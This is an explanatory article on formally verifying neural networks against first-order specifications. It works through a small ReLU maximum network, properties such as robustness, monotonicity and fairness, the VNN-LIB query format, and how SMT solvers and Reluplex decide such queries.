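# Checking learned models against first-order specifications, and the limits of formal verification for machine learning

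## What does it mean to check a learned model against a formula?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a requirement written in logic. Engineers first developed it for hardware and for programs written by people. Since about 2010, researchers have also applied it to models learned from data, especially neural networks, which are functions built from layers of simple arithmetic. A learned model takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label or manoeuvre. Verifying the model means proving that every input in a stated set leads to an output that a logical formula allows.

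Instead of checking a learned model against a formula, developers usually hold back part of the data, run the model on it and average the errors. This measures the model's error on the inputs they tried and, under statistical assumptions, estimates its average error on similar inputs. It cannot prove a claim about every input when the inputs are real numbers, because there are infinitely many of them. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing an ordinary program can show that it has bugs but not that it has none. Engineers had tested ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered that insufficient for the neural networks that were to replace the system's lookup table, because a fault can lie between any two tested points.

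An early experiment shows that a learned model can test well and still violate a specification. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella trained a small network to predict the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. In all 141 training examples the tip lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, the range they regarded as safe. They then retrained the network once for each example, leaving that example out and testing on it. The typical error was 0.024 metres and the worst 0.123, which they called very satisfactory for a network of this kind. But when they checked every combination of joint angles in the allowed ranges, the prediction did not always stay within ±0.35 metres, or even within ±0.45 or ±0.55. The smallest bound they tried that their tool could prove was ±0.575. So for some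 allowed angles the network predicted a position at least 0.2 metres outside the range of its training data.

### The vocabulary

In learning theory, a hypothesis is the function that a learning algorithm returns, so here it means the same as "the trained model". For example, an algorithm run on house sales data might return the hypothesis "price = 50,000 + 2,000 × floor area". A specification is a formula stating what the model must do on a given set of inputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a small example for the function that adds 1 to its input: whenever x is at most 0.1, the output must be at most 1. The function violates this specification because it returns 1.1 when x = 0.1. An input that makes a model violate its specification is called a counterexample.

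Specifications need quantifiers, the phrases "for all" (written ∀) and "there exists" (written ∃). A first-order constraint is a formula built from variables, arithmetic, comparisons, the words "and", "or" and "not", and these quantifiers. "First-order" means that the quantifiers range over individual numbers, not sets or functions. The order of the quantifiers can change whether a formula is true. Over the real numbers, "for all x there exists a y such that y > x" is true, but "there exists a y such that for all x, y > x" is false.

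A formula is satisfiable if some choice of numbers for its variables makes it true. For example, "x − y > 0 and x ≥ 0" is satisfiable because x = 1 and y = 0 make it true. A formula is valid if every choice makes it true, as with "if x < y, then x < (x + y)/2". A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. The field relies heavily on this fact because it lets a program prove a statement about infinitely many inputs by searching for a violation and showing that none exists. SMT solvers, which decide whether a formula over a theory such as real arithmetic is satisfiable, do this search. Because the solver checks the negation of the desired property, when Katz and colleagues report "SAT", it has found a counterexample, and "UNSAT" means the property holds.

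### A network small enough to check by hand

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to the result. A layered network feeds the output of each layer into the next, and the layers before the final one are called hidden layers. In most of the work described here, the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. It is linear on each side of zero, so a network made of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions and the network is a linear function plus a constant on each region.

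The running example has two inputs, three hidden units and no biases. It computes

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2).

Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, used the network ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) to illustrate how a network computes a function, and Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses it as a first example to verify. Its output is always the larger of the two inputs. The difference ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) always equals x2, since it is x2 − 0 if x2 ≥ 0 and 0 − (−x2) if x2 < 0. The second and third hidden units therefore carry x2 through a layer that would otherwise replace its negative values with 0, and the whole expression simplifies to ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. If x1 ≥ x2, this is x1 − x2 + x2 = x1. If x1 < x2, it is 0 + x2 = x2. With inputs −2 and −7, the hidden units take the values 5, 0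 and 7, and the output is 5 + 0 − 7 = −2.

"It computes the maximum" is easy to write as a formula. Let N stand for the network, ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ⇒ for "if … then":

∀x1 ∀x2 ∀y ( N(x1, x2) = y ⇒ ( y ≥ x1 ∧ y ≥ x2 ∧ (y = x1 ∨ y = x2) ) ).

In words, the output is always at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. Without the final clause, a network computing |x1| + |x2| would also satisfy the formula, because that sum is never smaller than either input. A network computing the minimum would satisfy it if the two inequalities were removed.

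Mathematicians have proved the same specification for larger networks. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, starts from the two identities used above, t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) and max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t), and builds an explicit network for the maximum of six numbers, with 17 units in one hidden layer and 41 in the other. Maxima matter in this theory because every continuous piecewise linear function can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of linear expressions. Hertrich and colleagues had conjectured that the number of hidden layers needed grows with the number of inputs. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, showed this was false by proving that two hidden layers suffice for any function that a ReLU network can compute.

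Trained networks rarely have such clean weights. Bollig sets beside the maximum network a second one of the same shape, with hidden units

h1 = ReLU(0.33·x1 + 0.2·x2), h2 = ReLU(−0.1·x1 + 1.13·x2), h3 = ReLU(1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2)

and output 0.24·h1 + 0.84·h2 + 0.97·h3 + 0.07. For the inputs (3, 2) it returns 3.049, and for (4, 9) it returns 9.026. Strictly, both are counterexamples to the formula, since 3.049 is neither 3 nor 2. A fairer specification would allow some tolerance: for all x1 and x2 between 0 and 10, the output must lie within 0.1 of the larger input. Both inputs pass that. Yet at (10, 0) the output is 10.853. Going through the cases as before shows that the error exceeds 0.1 only in a thin wedge of the square, where x2 is less than about a twelfth of x1. The wedge takes up under 4 per cent of the area, and twenty tests drawn uniformly at random would miss it altogether nearly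 half the time. Outside the square things get much worse. At (−5, −5) all three hidden units are off and the network returns 0.07.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that carries out such checks. It is sound if it returns "verified" only when the property holds in its mathematical model, which usually uses exact real arithmetic without the rounding of a physical computer. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and finds a counterexample to every false one.

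The maximum network shows how a verifier can be sound but incomplete. Suppose the verifier tracks only the smallest and largest value each unit can take, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Then x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit lies between 0 and 1. The second unit also lies between 0 and 1, and the third is 0. Adding these ranges gives an output between 0 and 2. The verifier can therefore prove that the output never exceeds 2. It cannot prove that the output never exceeds 1, although this is true, because separate ranges don't record how the first two units depend on each other. When x2 is 1, the second unit is 1 but the first is 0, so their sum is only 1. The verifier therefore has to return "unknown" when asked whether the output can exceed 1.

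Papers differ in how they use the terms "soundness" and "completeness". The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applies soundness only to the answer "holds" and counts a false alarm against completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples. Albarghouthi instead applies both terms to the translation of a network into a formula.

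### Why "this is a dog" resists a formula

Unlike the maximum function, most tasks that people give to neural networks have no definition to check against. A network receives a small grey picture of a handwritten digit as a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. A formula for "this image shows a dog" would have to be true of every list of pixel values that depicts a dog, in any pose and light, and false of all others, including pictures of wolves. Nobody knows how to write such a formula, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably no longer need the network. Albarghouthi thinks it unrealistic to prove that a network recognises cats or translates English into Hindi correctly, and proposes to verify particular desirable properties instead.

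"Small changes do not alter the label" is such a property. Fix one image c with n pixels, and let label(·) be the position of the largest score in the output. The requirement is then

∀x ( |x1 − c1| ≤ 0.1 ∧ … ∧ |xn − cn| ≤ 0.1 ⇒ label(N(x)) = label(N(c)) ).

Local robustness means that a model's output stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of one given input. The formula for this property uses only subtraction, comparison and the network itself. It compares the model's answer on one image with its answers on neighbouring images, so it doesn't need terms such as "dog" to describe what the images depict.

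That is also its weakness, because a network that labels every image "cupboard" satisfies the formula for every c. An engineer who looks at c and sees a dog can partly fix this by replacing label(N(c)) in the formula with "dog". That judgement covers only c and the images close to it. Requirements are easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues could require that if an intruding aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Someone who knows about collision avoidance still has to think of the requirement, and Albarghouthi counts himself among those who find specification harder than verification.

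### Three places where learning can enter

So far, the model has been learned and a person has written the specification. A predicate in the specification, or the whole specification, can also be learned, and a proof means something different in each case.

A predicate is a condition that is true or false of its arguments, such as "y ≥ x1" or "there is a pedestrian ahead". The pedestrian predicate is hard to write as a formula for the same reason as the dog one. An engineer who wants to prove that a driving controller brakes for pedestrians may therefore train a second network, D, to detect them, and write the specification "for every camera image x, if D(x) > 0, then the controller brakes". Bollig's specification language permits this because a formula may refer to several networks. A proof would show that the controller brakes whenever D(x) > 0, but not that D detects the pedestrians who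 are there.

A specification can also come from a learner, as when a program infers a rule from examples or a language model translates an English sentence into a formula. Suppose a program is given examples in which the inputs (3, 2) produce 3 and (4, 9) produce 9, and it proposes the rule "the output is at least as large as each input". The rule fits the examples and is true of the maximum, but it is the same incomplete formula as before, which |x1| + |x2| also satisfies. A sound verifier can establish that a model obeys this rule, but a different kind of check is needed to determine whether it is the rule people wanted.

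### From program proofs to network verifiers

In 1949, Turing published a proof about a program that computes factorials. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, date the first systematic methods to the work of Floyd, Hoare and Naur in the late 1960s. In the 1980s, Clarke and Emerson, and independently Queille and Sifakis, invented model checking, which explores every state of a finite model of a system. Urban and Miné credit Pulina and Tacchella with the first formal verification method for neural networks, published in 2010 and evaluated on a network with three hidden units. Pulina and Tacchella's follow-up work reached 20 hidden units. Stronger tools appeared around 2017, including Planet, by Ehlers, DLV, by Huang and colleagues, and Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of ACAS Xu networks with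 300 ReLU units each. Developers of verifiers now compare their tools in a recurring contest, most recently in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

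## How is a requirement written as a first-order constraint?

A verifier can only process requirements in a language with fixed rules. The usual choice for neural networks is linear real arithmetic, which is first-order logic over the real numbers with one restriction: a formula may add variables and multiply them by constants, but it may not multiply one variable by another. Bollig defines the language in two lines:

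t ::= a·x | b | t + t

φ ::= t ≤ t | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ∃x φ

The first line defines a term t as a constant times a variable, a constant alone, or the sum of two terms. The second defines a formula φ as a comparison between two terms, the negation (¬) of a formula, two formulas joined by "or", or a formula preceded by "there exists x". The constants a and b are rational numbers.

The other logical operators are shorthand. "φ and ψ" stands for ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ), "if φ then ψ" stands for ¬φ ∨ ψ, and "for all x, φ" stands for ¬∃x ¬φ. Absolute values can also be expressed, since |x − c| ≤ 0.1 means that x − c ≤ 0.1 and c − x ≤ 0.1. A formula can therefore measure the distance between two inputs by their largest difference in any coordinate, or by the sum of the absolute differences (the Manhattan distance). It cannot use straight-line distance, which requires squaring variables.

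Bollig then adds one more kind of formula, N(x1, …, xm) = (y1, …, yn). It is true when the network N returns the outputs y1 to yn for the inputs x1 to xm. For ReLU networks this addition is only a convenience, because linear real arithmetic can already describe what each unit does. A unit with weights a1 to am, bias b and output h satisfies

∃z ( z = b + a1·x1 + … + am·xm ∧ ( (z ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ h = z) ) ).

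Here z is the weighted sum plus the bias, and the two sides of the "or" are the two cases of the ReLU. To describe a whole network, Bollig joins these formulas with "and" and puts "there exists" in front of every hidden value. The maximum network from the previous section becomes

∃h1 ∃h2 ∃h3 ( h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) ∧ h2 = ReLU(x2) ∧ h3 = ReLU(−x2) ∧ y = h1 + h2 − h3 ),

where each equation with a ReLU abbreviates the formula above. A program can do this translation in polynomial time.

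### Six properties and their quantifiers

In the formulas below, x stands for the list of inputs (x1, …, xn), x′ stands for a second list, and N(x) stands for the network's output on x.

**Local robustness.** The previous section gave this formula for one image c. If the correct label is "dog", y1 is its score and ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel, it becomes

∀x ∀y ( |x1 − c1| ≤ ε ∧ … ∧ |xn − cn| ≤ ε ∧ N(x) = y ⇒ y1 > y2 ∧ … ∧ y1 > ym ).

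Fixing the correct label in advance keeps the conclusion short. Bollig's general formula for "these two outputs have the same label" allows for ties, so it lists every possible set of top-scoring labels, which makes 1,024 cases for ten labels.

**Monotonicity.** A bank may want a credit score never to fall when income, the first feature, rises:

∀x ∀x′ ( x1 ≤ x1′ ∧ x2 = x2′ ∧ … ∧ xn = xn′ ⇒ N(x) ≤ N(x′) ).

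The equalities in the middle hold the other features fixed. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) gives a formula for the decreasing version of this property that omits them. Without them, the formula also compares applicants whose other features differ. If two applicants have the same income, the condition x1 ≤ x1′ holds in both directions, so their scores must be equal, and the network has to ignore every feature except income. The maximum network is monotone in its first input, but it fails the formula without the equalities because moving from (0, 5) to (1, 0) raises the first input while the output falls from 5 to 1.

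**Fairness as independence from a sensitive feature.** If the first feature records gender, the requirement is

∀x ∀x′ ( x2 = x2′ ∧ … ∧ xn = xn′ ⇒ label(N(x)) = label(N(x′)) ).

One fairness requirement is that any two applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision. Boetius and Leue consider this definition too simple, because a developer can satisfy it just by withholding gender from the network, which may still infer it from other features.

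**Equivalence.** Two networks N1 and N2 assign the same label to every input in a region R:

∀x ( x ∈ R ⇒ label(N1(x)) = label(N2(x)) ).

Bollig gives the example of replacing a large network with a smaller, faster one that should be equivalent to it. If the outputs are numerical, they only have to agree within a tolerance. The earlier requirement that the trained network's output stay within 0.1 of the larger input is an equivalence of this kind, where N1 is the network that computes the maximum exactly.

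**Injectivity.** Different inputs always produce different outputs:

∀x ∀x′ ( N(x) = N(x′) ⇒ x = x′ ).

**Surjectivity.** Every possible output comes from some input:

∀y ∃x ( N(x) = y ).

The maximum network is surjective, since the input (y, y) produces y. It isn't injective, because (3, 2) and (3, 1) both produce 3.

The first five formulas need only "for all", because one or two inputs are enough to show a violation of each. If monotonicity fails, running the network on some pair of inputs will confirm the failure, so a solver only has to search for such a pair. If surjectivity fails, the counterexample is an output that no input produces. Running the network on any number of inputs cannot confirm this, since the next input might produce that output. The negation of surjectivity, "there exists a y such that for all x, N(x) ≠ y", still contains a "for all".

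The "there exists" in the translation of a network doesn't change the pattern of the other five formulas. "If there is a z such that A, then B" means the same as "for every z, if A then B", provided that B does not mention z. The hidden values are on the "if" side of these formulas, so their "there exists" quantifiers become "for all" when moved to the front.

Surjectivity is rarely a practical requirement, but other useful questions also mix the two quantifiers. Suppose a bank's network refuses an applicant a, and the applicant asks for the smallest change that would raise the score above 0.9. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, write the condition on the changed application x as

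F(x) > 0.9 ∧ ∀y ( F(y) > 0.9 ⇒ d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a) ),

where F is the network's function and d is a distance. The statement that such an x exists has the pattern "there exists, for all". Mixing quantifiers generally makes a formula more expensive to decide.

### Comparing several runs

Local robustness concerns one run of the network at a time, because c and its label are fixed. Monotonicity, fairness and injectivity are hyperproperties, meaning that they compare two or more runs of the same model. (Some authors use the word more loosely. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, apply it to properties that must hold for every input, and not just for inputs close to the data.)

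Global robustness, which extends local robustness to every input, is also a hyperproperty. Boetius and Leue point out that only a network that gives every input the same label can satisfy the obvious formula, "for all x and x′, if they lie within δ of each other, they get the same label". Any two images are connected by a series of steps smaller than δ, and the formula forbids the label to change at any step. They describe two ways around this. An engineer can require that the scores change by at most ε, or add a label meaning "not robust here" and exempt the inputs that receive it. A third option, Lipschitz continuity, limits the change in the output to a constant K times the change in the input.

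Most verifiers only accept properties of a single run. Self-composition gets round this by building a larger network that contains several copies of the original. Take the claim that the maximum network is monotone in its first input when all values lie between 0 and 10. The larger network has three inputs, a, b and x2, and works in three stages:

1. It sorts a and b and forms the two inputs (min(a, b), x2) and (max(a, b), x2).
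2. It runs one copy of the maximum network on each, which gives the outputs y and y′.
3. It returns y′ − y.

With a = 4, b = 1 and x2 = 2, the copies receive (1, 2) and (4, 2) and return 2 and 4, so the result is 4 − 2 = 2. The maximum network is monotone in its first input exactly when the result is never negative for any a, b and x2, a condition that applies to each run of the larger network separately. ReLU units can sort a and b exactly because they can compute a maximum, and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).

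Boetius and Leue proved that the same construction works whenever one small network can generate the inputs to compare and another can test the outputs. They built both networks by hand for monotonicity, global robustness, Lipschitz continuity and fairness. Fairness needs one copy of the model for each value of the sensitive feature. With this construction, the verifier only has to handle inputs in a box and an output that must be at least 0, but it must accept networks whose connections branch and rejoin. They ran no experiments, so they don't show how well general verifiers handle the extra copies. They report that verifiers could not handle global robustness in 2017, but that specialised methods have since succeeded.

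No number of copies of the network would be enough to express surjectivity, because any finite set of runs from a network that misses some outputs could also have come from one that reaches them all.

### What the network's function cannot reveal

The formulas so far treat the network as a black box, since they refer to its inputs and outputs but never to its weights. Grohe and colleagues compared this approach with a white-box one. Their black-box language, FO(R), is first-order logic over the real numbers with a symbol F for the network's function. Its formulas can multiply variables together, and its linear part matches the language used above for a single network.

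In their white-box language, FO(SUM), the network is a graph of neurons with a weight on each connection and a bias on each neuron. The variables range over neurons instead of real numbers. A formula can do arithmetic on the weights and, above all, add up a quantity over all neurons that meet a condition. The language is close to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, this expression computes the output for an input v:

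b(out) + Σ w(u, out) · ReLU( w(in, u)·v + b(u) ), summed over all hidden neurons u.

FO(SUM) can also express whether the first hidden layer has more than a million neurons, or which neurons one could remove without changing the output on a given input by more than ε. FO(R) cannot express either, because it refers only to the function a network computes, and networks with different neurons can compute the same function. For example, adding a hidden neuron whose outgoing weights are all 0 changes the number of neurons but not the function.

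FO(R) also cannot express some properties of the function itself. Grohe and colleagues proved that no FO(R) formula expresses "the integral of F from 0 to 1 is zero" for every piecewise linear F. Given two finite sets of points, red and white, they build a function that is zero except for a narrow upward tooth at each red point and an equally large downward tooth at each white point. Its integral is zero exactly when there are as many red points as white ones, so a formula for the integral would yield a formula for "these two sets have the same size". By a known result in logic, no single first-order formula can compare finite sets of every size, even with the arithmetic of the real numbers. So no single black-box formula can require a network's average output over an interval to be zero.

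FO(SUM) can express the integral because the points where the function bends can be computed from the weights. For example, the hidden units of the network ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) switch on where their weighted sums reach zero, at x = 0, 1 and 2. The function's values at these points are 0, 1 and 0. The graph is a straight line between neighbouring bends, so the area under each piece is the average of the heights at its two ends times its width. The two pieces each have area 0.5, so the integral from 0 to 2 is 1.

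The white-box language, FO(SUM), has no way to repeat a step an unknown number of times, so a formula that computes the network's output must spell out every layer. Grohe and colleagues proved that if the depth is unknown, FO(SUM) cannot express any non-trivial fact about the function F that the network computes, not even F(0) = 0. Their main theorem is that when the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, every linear black-box formula has an equivalent in FO(SUM), which they sum up as "SQL can verify neural networks." The proof divides the space of real numbers into finitely many cells and identifies each cell by a few neurons, so that a statement about all real numbers becomes one about finitely many neurons. The theorem shows what the language can express but doesn't provide a fast verifier.

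### VNN-LIB, the format that solvers read

Verifiers accept much less than full linear real arithmetic. Their common format is VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB query lists conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, and the verifier checks whether some input meets them all. The query has no explicit quantifiers, only an implicit "there exists" in front. To check a "for all" property, the user therefore has to negate it and look for a counterexample.

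VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed one network per query and had no formal grammar. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in this format, because the file lists every pixel separately. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds that different verifiers had adopted incompatible variants of the syntax. To check a hyperproperty, users had to merge several copies of a network into one file. The verifier then checked a different file from the one the developer would deploy, and it could not reuse what it had derived about one copy when checking the others.

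*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 14 December 2025) announced a version with a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means. A query can now refer to several networks and to values in hidden layers. An "equal-to" declaration marks two networks as copies of the same model, which suits monotonicity and global robustness. "Isomorphic-to" marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Each query also declares its number type. Declaring "real" lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the deployed model will round its numbers.

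Without its version line, a query for the trained network's tolerance of 0.1 looks like this:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 10.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 10.0)))
(assert (or
  (and (> Y[0] (+ X[0] 0.1)) (> Y[0] (+ X[1] 0.1)))
  (< Y[0] (- X[0] 0.1))
  (< Y[0] (- X[1] 0.1))))
```

Operators come before their arguments, and numbering starts at 0. The first two assertions place both inputs between 0 and 10. The last one describes a violation, in which the output is more than 0.1 above both inputs or more than 0.1 below one of them. The input (10, 0), with output 10.853, satisfies the query, so the network fails the requirement.

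The new definition still depends on ONNX, the file format in which developers usually supply the network. ONNX has no formal semantics, so no document defines mathematically what function a given file computes. Roy and colleagues listed what a semantics for ONNX would have to provide and defined VNN-LIB relative to that list. They checked the consistency of the whole standard in Agda, a program for machine-checked proofs. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX, but it has not announced a release date. Verifiers are still moving to VNN-LIB 2.0. Daggitt's team released libraries for reading it and offered to help developers upgrade, but in May 2026 Roy and colleagues still described version 1.0 as the widely adopted version.

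### From physical units to network inputs

Writing queries by hand is difficult even in the new format. *Verifying a specification*, a documentation page for the higher-level specification language Vehicle, says that queries are often extremely large and hard to read, and that many verifiers do not support "or". For such a verifier, the query above would have to be split into three. A Vehicle user writes the original property with its quantifiers, and a compiler produces the queries.

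Suppose the trained network reports the higher of two thermometer readings, t1 and t2, each between 0 and 100 °C. Developers commonly rescale inputs before training, and here the network receives each reading divided by 10. The program multiplies the network's output by 10 to get degrees again. The requirement is that the reported temperature be within 1 °C of the higher reading:

∀t1 ∀t2 ( 0 ≤ t1 ≤ 100 ∧ 0 ≤ t2 ≤ 100 ⇒ |10·N(t1/10, t2/10) − max(t1, t2)| ≤ 1 ).

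VNN-LIB has no variables for t1 and t2, only for the network's own inputs and outputs. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2026), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, describe how the compiler removes them. Applied to the thermometers, it works as follows:

1. The compiler negates the property. It now looks for readings in the allowed range for which the error exceeds 1 °C.
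2. It replaces the network with new variables x1, x2 and y, and records that x1 = t1/10 and x2 = t2/10.
3. It solves these equations for the readings, which gives t1 = 10·x1 and t2 = 10·x2, and substitutes the results everywhere.
4. It writes out the remaining conditions, which mention only x1, x2 and y. After dividing by 10, they are the conditions in the query above.

The counterexample (10, 0) now has a physical meaning: with readings of 100 °C and 0 °C, the program reports 108.53 °C.

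The third step can require solving several equations together. In an example by Daggitt and colleagues, the network receives the sum and the difference of two quantities, x1 = a1 + a2 and x2 = a1 − a2, so the compiler has to solve for a1 = 0.5·(x1 + x2) and a2 = 0.5·(x1 − x2). Standard elimination takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables in the worst case, which is impractical even for the 784 pixels of a small digit image. The compiler therefore substitutes whole lists of numbers at once where it can. In tests with 100 to 6,000 inputs, its running time for robustness and monotonicity properties grew linearly with the number of inputs. It compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties, specified in radians and metres per second, into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds.

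The compiler has two main restrictions. It rejects any property that mixes "for all" with "there exists", so it cannot handle surjectivity. It must also be able to recover the user's quantities from the network's inputs. With a solver for linear equations, it can undo a division by 10 but not a squaring.

Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between the user's quantities and the network's numbers the embedding gap. They divide a proof about a complete program into three claims. The first is that the network satisfies a formula about its own inputs and outputs. The second is that any network satisfying this formula meets the physical requirement once the program adds the conversions. The third is that any component meeting the physical requirement makes the whole program behave as intended. A verifier proves only the first claim. If an engineer makes a mistake converting the units by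 hand, the verifier may correctly prove a formula that has little to do with the thermometers. Vehicle's compiler does this conversion automatically, and Vehicle can pass the result to Agda for a proof of the third claim.

Some conversions are inexact even when nobody makes a mistake. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no question that the network receives as 1 or 0. The exact condition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each such "or" makes the query require more computation, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. This interval includes values such as 0.97, which match neither answer. A proof for the whole interval still covers 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 describes a situation that cannot occur.

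## How does a solver decide whether a network satisfies the formula?

A solver proves a property by showing that it has no counterexample. For example, the maximum network, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), satisfies the property "the output is at most 1.2" when both inputs are between 0 and 1, because the larger of two such numbers cannot exceed 1. To prove this, the solver negates the property and looks for inputs in the range that make y greater than 1.2.

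Number the hidden units 1 to 3, and write z for the weighted sum that enters a unit and h for the number that leaves it. The query is then a list of conditions that must all hold at once:

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

z1 = x1 − x2, z2 = x2, z3 = −x2

h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2), h3 = ReLU(z3)

y = h1 + h2 − h3, y > 1.2

Everything here is linear except the ReLUs, which the solver replaces with the two linear cases from the previous section. Either the unit is inactive, with z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or it is active, with z > 0 and h = z. Albarghouthi shows that the length of this exact encoding grows in proportion to the number of units and connections. Curved activation functions are harder to encode. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−t), has no exact encoding in linear real arithmetic, so a solver has to enclose its curve in boxes. One box might allow any output between 0.5 and about 0.73 for inputs between 0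 and 1. A proof that uses the boxes also holds for the real network, but a solution found with them may pair an input with an output that the network never gives for it.

### Simplex and DPLL(T)

Once the solver has chosen a case for every ReLU, only linear conditions remain. The simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947, can decide whether they are compatible. Suppose unit 1 is active, so h1 = x1 − x2. Since x2 is never negative, h2 = x2 and h3 = 0, and the output simplifies to y = x1. Simplex then works as follows, treating "greater than 1.2" as "at least 1.2":

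1. It starts with every variable at 0. The output y is too small, so it raises x1 to 1.2, which brings y to 1.2.
2. Now x1 is above its limit of 1. Lowering x1 would also lower y, which is already at its minimum.
3. No other variable can help, so the conditions contradict each other.

DPLL(T) is the standard way to combine such a method with the "or"s in a formula. DPLL is an algorithm for true-or-false variables, named after its inventors Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, and the T stands for "theory", here linear real arithmetic. DPLL(T) replaces each inequality with a true-or-false variable, such as p for "x1 − x2 ≤ 0". A SAT solver, which handles formulas made of such variables, assigns them values, and simplex checks whether the corresponding inequalities are compatible. If they are not, the SAT solver excludes that combination and tries another. In the example, simplex has already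 ruled out the case where p is false. If p is true, unit 1 is inactive and y = x2, which again cannot reach 1.2. No combination remains, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the property.

A network with n ReLUs has 2^n combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. A SAT solver doesn't have to check them individually, because if a case for one unit contradicts a case for another, it can rule out every combination that contains both. But this was not enough for general-purpose solvers in 2017, when Katz and colleagues gave several of them eight simple queries about networks with 300 units and allowed four hours for each query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none, and Yices and MathSAT answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to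 split a ReLU into cases.

### How Reluplex delays the split

Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to delay these splits as long as possible. Simplex lets variables go outside their bounds temporarily while it searches. Reluplex also lets a unit's z and h temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and repairs the pair later by changing one of them.

Suppose the property is now "the output is at most 0.9", which is false. Reluplex could look for an output of at least 0.95 like this:

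1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises h1 to 0.95.
2. Now h1 is 0.95 but z1 is still 0, which breaks the ReLU. Reluplex raises z1 to 0.95.
3. Because z1 = x1 − x2, the input x1 has to rise to 0.95 as well. All the conditions now hold.

The input (0.95, 0) gives the output 0.95, so it is a counterexample. Reluplex found it without ever splitting unit 1 into cases.

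Reluplex could also have repaired the pair in step 2 by setting h1 back to 0. The output would then have been too small again, and the two repairs could have alternated forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each unit and splits a unit that needs too many. Katz and colleagues set the limit at five.

Reluplex also derives tighter limits for the variables as it runs. If it can show that a unit's z is always positive, that unit must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 per cent of the units settled all the others. For 300 units, that reduces 2^300 combinations to at most about 2^30, or a billion. When the limits on a variable contradict each other, Reluplex identifies the split that caused the contradiction. If that was the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex undoes the three later ones at once.

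Reluplex answered all eight test queries, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each. All eight had solutions, so the comparison tested how well the solvers find solutions, not how well they prove that none exist. Later solvers extended the idea of repairing broken ReLUs. Marabou 2.0 adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and uses gradients to reduce the total towards zero, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026).

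### Bounds for a whole region

Most current verifiers start by calculating bounds that hold for every input in the region. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes a smallest and a largest possible value through the network one layer at a time. For a layer with weights W and biases b, and inputs between l and u, the new bounds are

lower = W⁺·l + W⁻·u + b, upper = W⁺·u + W⁻·l + b,

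where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. To get the lower bound, a positive weight multiplies the smallest value of its input and a negative weight multiplies the largest. For z1 = x1 − x2 this gives 0 − 1 = −1 as the lower bound and 1 − 0 = 1 as the upper one.

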